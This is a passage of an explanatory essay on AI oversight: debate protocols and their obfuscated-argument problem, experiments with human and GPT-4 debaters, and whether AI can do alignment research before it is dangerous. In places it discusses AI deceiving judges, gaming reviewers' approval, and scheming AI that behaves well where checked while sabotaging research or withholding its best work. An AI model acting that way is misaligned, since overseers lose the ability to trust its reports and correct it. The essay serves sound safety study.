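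Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They thought the same limit might apply to amplification, and that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. An expert may have good grounds, from long experience, for 90% confidence in an answer, but be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. This seriously weakens the original hope for debate, because the PSPACE theorem assumed debaters who could always find the error, and these experiments suggest that a liar can often construct an argument whose error real debaters cannot find.

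The most direct reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Its protocol no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and a human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

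Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true, but that they are certainly not all true. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, and a human checks it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim and would have lost nine debates out of ten. A separate reward at the start depends on how well Alice's answer agrees with Bob's estimate of the right one, so she does best by answering truthfully.

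The protocol assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, unlike the fragile arguments that Li and colleagues later ruled out. If she has only fragile arguments for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs by rejecting true claims, not by rewarding false ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Each claim may split into only a few subclaims, because the computation that the proof allows Bob grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

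Another difficulty is that the proof doesn't show how to train Bob. It shows that a suitable Bob exists who needs not much more computation than Alice, but it constructs him using correct answers that would take an exponential amount of computation to obtain. Training would have to find him some other way, and the paper reports no experiments on whether it can. The main theorem in an earlier version also contained an error, which three of the coauthors found and corrected by redefining stability. The theorem now solves the 2020 problem in theory for arguments that meet its conditions, but nobody has established how many of the arguments that matter in practice meet them.

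### Tests with language models

The closest early test of the recursive idea was an OpenAI project on summarizing novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-3, which could read only a few pages at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and a reward model learned from their choices. The people judging a summary compared it only with the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book, which would have made each judgment cost more than 50 times as much.

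For the final evaluation, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Some errors came from splitting the books into passages. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

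Leike and colleagues had asked whether errors would accumulate from one level to the next. They did in this experiment, where whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level. Training on all levels also worked no better than training on just the first group of passages and their combined summary. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI can summarize today. Error accumulation still matters for tasks too large for any model to take in.

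Wu and colleagues write that their method can count as recursive reward modeling, because the lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones. It was a mild version, though, because the helper and the agent being evaluated did the same job, a fixed program did all the splitting of the task, and nobody used the helper to look for flaws in the agent's work.

Two years later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran a larger test of debate, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They asked judges difficult questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team.

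The judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser. The debates were about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by exposing selective quotation. About half of the wrong verdicts in sessions with one adviser came after the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser.

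When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the sessions with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted less of the story, repeated itself and was poor at deceiving judges. Michael and colleagues infer that debate becomes more useful as debaters become more skilled, while a lone adviser becomes more dangerous. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing humans with GPT-4, and they differ in much besides skill. The researchers also added the sessions with one adviser partway through the project, so those sessions are not perfectly matched with the debates.

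Most later trials have used a language model as the judge too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in the work up to 2024 that debate makes verdicts more accurate on standard question sets. Such trials are cheap to run and can show whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but they leave out the weaknesses of human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They found that the style of argument alone could move verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

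In nearly all of these experiments, the judge lacks information. Someone who could see the whole digit, photograph or story could usually have answered the question without a debate. Supervising a system that reasons better than people is a different problem, because the judge may have every relevant fact and still not follow the argument. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result applies when the gap between judge and debaters is in skill rather than information.

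The physics puzzles came closest to testing this, since the judges had the whole question and lacked only the understanding, and those debates worked least reliably. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Barnes and colleagues were aiming for more than 90% accuracy, which the 84% of 2023 would also have missed, and were actively looking for ways to make their rules fail. But a quotation can settle an argument about what happens in a story, while the judge of an argument about why the water level stays the same has to follow the physics.

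## Whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes dangerous

Even if people cannot follow the arguments of a very capable AI, a less capable one might first work out how to align it. In this approach, called automated alignment research, AI produces the ideas, experiments and results itself rather than only assisting human supervisors. The approach depends on a period in which AI can do this research usefully but is not yet dangerous. The window question is whether such a period exists and lasts long enough.

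For the plan to work, AI has to become useful for alignment research early enough that the research can be done before AI becomes dangerous. People also have to be able to tell good research from bad, or they will act on wrong results. Developers have to use that time for alignment, even though they could use the same staff and computers to make AI more capable. The 2018 proposals are most relevant to telling good research from bad.

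### How long the gap has to be

Suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research 18 months before it becomes dangerous. Without its help, researchers get 18 months of work done. If AI triples the speed of alignment research, they get 54 months of work done. But the same AI can probably speed up AI research in general. If AI progress also triples, AI becomes dangerous after only 6 months, and researchers get 18 months of work done, the same as they would have without its help.

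With these simplifications, the work done equals the original gap, times the speed-up of alignment research, divided by the speed-up of AI progress. AI help can leave researchers worse off if it speeds up AI progress more than alignment research. For example, if alignment research doubles in speed while AI progress quadruples, they get 9 months of work done instead of 18.

Nobody knows how much alignment work is enough. In 2018, Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that building AI safely would add two years to development. To fit those into an 18-month gap, alignment research would have to speed up by a third more than AI progress does. The work needed could also be much greater. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), Christiano thought that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. To fit a century of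 work into 18 months, research would have to go about 67 times faster, even if AI progress did not accelerate.

Speed-ups of that size require nearly complete automation. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike pictured AI taking over research one type of task at a time, rather than one employee's job at a time. Leike said AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks for this to produce a lot of research. If all tasks take people equally long and AI does its share instantly, research becomes three times as fast when AI does two thirds of the tasks, and 100 times as fast when it does 99%. A 67-fold speed-up would leave people only 1.5% of the tasks. So a few tasks that AI does badly, such as deciding which results to believe, could hold up all the others.

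### AI researchers in the early proposals

The 2018 papers were about assisted supervision, but the one from DeepMind discusses AI as a researcher in two places. One is the "academic researcher task", in which an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a paper about them. A second agent helps the user judge the paper by checking whether the experiments were sound, whether the write-up matches the results, and whether any of it is new or interesting. Leike and colleagues argue that assessing research is often much easier than doing it, and that peer reviewers routinely assess it. The example is about research in general, but if the agent's paper were about alignment, this would be automated alignment research checked through assisted supervision.

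The other passage comes in a survey of alternatives to reward modeling. Leike and colleagues doubt that agents trained to imitate people will stay competitive, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it copies. But they suggest that such agents could be a "stepping stone", acting as "research assistants" for other alignment work. They mention this only in passing and do not discuss whether the assistants would be available before AI becomes dangerous.

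Christiano's standard of success also left much of the work to later systems. As Bergal reports it, the aim was to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a place as humans were in when building them, rather than to ensure that all future intelligences are aligned. This requires much less of human researchers than a permanent solution would. It may still be hard to achieve, because a good place presumably includes enough time. If people have an 18-month gap to work in and leave their AI successors 6 months for a harder version of the problem, they may have failed by this standard even if those successors are perfectly aligned.

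### Whether help comes before danger

In the March 2018 exchange about amplification, Yudkowsky argued that AI's help would come too late. To learn to imitate a person exactly, a model would have to be able to represent something as complex as a human brain. He thought such a model would already be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. There could then be a "dangerous delay" between the first AI able to do great harm and the first AI good enough at imitation to make amplification safe. Other developers could build the dangerous kind during that delay. The imitator itself would also be a powerful system that nobody had yet aligned.

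Yudkowsky thought developers who settled for a cruder imitation would only exchange one problem for another. In his view, even an AI that imitated people with an IQ of 90, each thinking for one day, would be smart enough to slip things past its overseers. If the imitation were weaker still, the thing imitated might no longer be intelligent or known to share human values.

Christiano replied that the chain could start with weak, imperfect agents. They would "mess up all over the place", but he aimed to train them so that being much less intelligent than a person would make them incompetent without making them misaligned. He acknowledged that this answers the objection only if the other parts of the plan work, including informed oversight. It also relies more on amplification, which would have to turn error-prone agents into useful ones before someone else built a dangerous system by a faster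 method. The objection about delay is strong against perfect imitation, which Christiano did not intend to use, but much weaker against the version he defended.

That exchange was about when a training method would become usable, but the same disagreement returned in 2022 over AI that does alignment research. Christiano described Yudkowsky as confident that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people, a view Christiano found unpersuasive. He suspected that Yudkowsky held it partly because Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself explosively before it became good at other kinds of research. Christiano guessed that self-improvement would become critical at about the time AI overtook people at AI research, and he gave roughly even odds that this would happen before the needed progress in alignment.

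In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Christiano discussed why machine learning might take over science before most other tasks. If it did, AI would be able to help with alignment early, but AI development is also research, so the same ability could bring danger early too.

### Leike's minimal viable product

By 2022 Leike had moved to OpenAI and made automated alignment research the main plan. He aimed to build a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest usable version of a product. In 2018 Leike and colleagues had used the term for a method that aligns agents well enough in practice. He now used it for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

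Leike argued that building an automated alignment researcher is a smaller goal than solving alignment outright. The system need not be smarter than the best human experts, since it can work faster and try many things at once. It doesn't need access to the open internet, and it doesn't have to reveal everything it knows as long as it sometimes says something helpful. Alignment teams also had more promising projects than people to work on them, and automation would let them use money and computers to do more of that research. If people can recognize a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust, then training from human feedback and ideas like recursive reward modeling might be enough to align such a system, which could then look for better alignment methods.

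The main drawback Leike named of building an AI alignment researcher was that it might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Experimental alignment work looks much like other machine learning research, so an AI that can do the first can probably do the second. Leike answered that machine learning research was very likely to be automated anyway, so the project would not change the overall rate of progress. Even if that is right, faster progress would still shorten the time between AI becoming able to help with alignment and becoming dangerous.

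In the online discussion of the proposal, Christiano said that getting good alignment research out of early AI was about as important as doing the research directly, but gave three reasons not to leave all the research to AI. First, AI might be better at causing trouble than at alignment. Second, some work can start only when earlier work is finished, so adding many AI researchers late might not speed it up much. Third, people who have done a lot of alignment research are more likely to recognize progress when an AI makes it.

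### Whether people can judge alignment research

Most of the discussion was about an assumption from the 2018 proposals, that judging work is easier than doing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that developers who select AI-generated research because it looks good to human reviewers also select research that fools those reviewers.

How much this matters depends on how often reviewers approve bad ideas. Leike had asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. Suppose 100 of the million are good, and reviewers recognize all 100 but also approve one bad idea in 1,000. They approve about 1,100 ideas, and only 9% of them are good. If AI assistance reduces that error rate to one in 100,000, they approve about 110 ideas, and 91% are good. Missing some good ideas would do much less harm because, as Leike pointed out, developers can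 use more computation to generate others.

Wentworth thought reviewers would do badly because nobody has found precise, robust formulations of the ideas in alignment, like those that let people check results in mathematics and physics. Christiano replied that recognizing a good formulation is also easier than inventing one. He placed alignment between the fields where checking work is much easier than producing it and those where it is hardly easier.

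Wentworth then argued that, of all the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction are good. Christiano replied that the same is true of documents that people write. Wentworth responded that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI might find it easier to make up a chain of reasoning that people can follow than to reason that way itself.

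Christiano thought it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluators are basically perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. The invented figures above favor Christiano, since better but still imperfect reviewing raised the share of good ideas from 9% to 91%. But that required a very low error rate, and the judges in the 2023 debates about stories were wrong 16% of the time. The example also assumes that bad ideas are random, whereas a model that learns to win approval would produce more of the bad ideas that reviewers miss.

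Another participant gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it may have taken only a tenth of the effort spent learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand, and still nobody can prove it secure. Christiano maintained that recognizing good encryption is easier than creating it, even though people often make mistakes. Both can be right, since checking one cipher may be easy once a field has spent decades learning how to check, but alignment is a young field and may not have that long.

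Leike separated a strong claim, that unaided people can reject every bad alignment proposal, from a weaker one, that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them. If the strong claim were true, ordinary reward modeling would be enough to train an automated researcher, but Leike thought it unlikely. Leike was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, though it depends on whether methods like debate and recursive reward modeling work. Leike had also argued that if people cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI assistance, they will not know which human proposals to adopt either. The problem is probably worse with AI proposals, however, because a human researcher is usually trying to solve alignment, while a model may have learned only to get the highest score.

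Wentworth later traced most of the dispute with Christiano to this one assumption. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) compares alignment research to household goods. It argues that most things in Wentworth's house, from the carpet to the refrigerator, would on close study turn out to have flaws that buyers do not notice and makers therefore have no reason to fix. Wentworth expects alignment work done by AI to have similar flaws, because the people ordering it do not know what to look for, but still sees some chance that handing most of the work to AI will succeed. A slightly flawed refrigerator still keeps food cold, so the comparison is better evidence that hidden defects are common than that they are disastrous.

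*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* attributes a related worry, "garbage-in, garbage-out", to both Yudkowsky and Wentworth. People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgments may repeat their mistakes.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

AI can now do some alignment research better than people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, a setup that stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher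 gets 60% of questions right and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model gets about 65% right, and a score of 0.97 means about 79%.

According to Anthropic, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and scored 0.23. Agents built on its model Claude then scored 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked far more hours than the people did, but the purpose of automation is to make that many hours affordable.

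The result may not carry over to larger systems. The two models in the experiment were small, and *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a secondhand summary, reports a statistically insignificant gain of 0.5 points on a production version of Claude. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people can judge AI research, because the researchers used a numerical score to decide which method was best. They could compute that score only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising an AI on questions beyond human ability.

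Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), had predicted that research of this kind would be the easiest to automate. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to improve a clear metric, "normal science" that people check through experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research that they can check only by thinking about it. People have a fairly good record of judging science and a much weaker one on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. Alignment research includes both. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first and use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual part. But research that makes AI more capable more often has a clear metric to improve, so it may be automated sooner, which would shrink the gap before alignment research had caught up.

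A follow-up in August 2026 also focused on measurable problems. Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers considered this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the AI cannot benefit from a human judge's errors. This is a sensible place to begin, but a model can score well on a deception benchmark and still be dishonest elsewhere.

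For work without such measures, Carlsmith is unsure how much AI assistance can help human judges. It seems hard, for instance, to help average online workers evaluate new research in string theory. Judges can also evaluate the process behind the research, by studying how an AI behaves on tasks they can check and estimating how it will behave on tasks they can't. This could answer part of Wentworth's objection, unless the AI is scheming, meaning that it deliberately misleads people to gain power. A scheming AI could behave well wherever people can check and still sabotage its research or hold back its best work.

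*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to address this danger. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate to be honest, and continue the training while it is in use. The argument holds only if the agent has become good at debate, if being good at debate makes it mostly honest, if it stays honest in use, and if the company can tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second condition. The last condition is more realistic in research than in many other uses, because others can often repeat an experiment before anyone relies on the result.

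In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which may make a scheming AI harder to catch. Christiano said in 2019 that he might change his mind based on whether future AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

Carlsmith argues that an AI able to take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as the top human experts. It would eventually need to do this research to align its own successors. If so, AI should be able to help by the time it becomes dangerous. But both could happen at the same time, and an AI that can help may not be willing to. The Anthropic experiments give better grounds for hope because the AI in them did useful work without having taken control of anything, though they don't show how much time is left before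 AI becomes dangerous.

Whether developers will use that time for alignment depends partly on competition. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to have no disadvantage in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to skip it. In 2018 Christiano thought a method that made AI even ten times slower would almost certainly fail. Automated research can be cheap, as the $18,000 experiment showed, but Carlsmith warns that developers with a capable automated researcher might still give it too little computing power, staff or time. In the example of the 18-month gap, developers would keep all 54 months of work if they could hold AI progress to its old pace while alignment research tripled in speed. A single developer can limit the pace of progress on its own models, but not on its competitors'.
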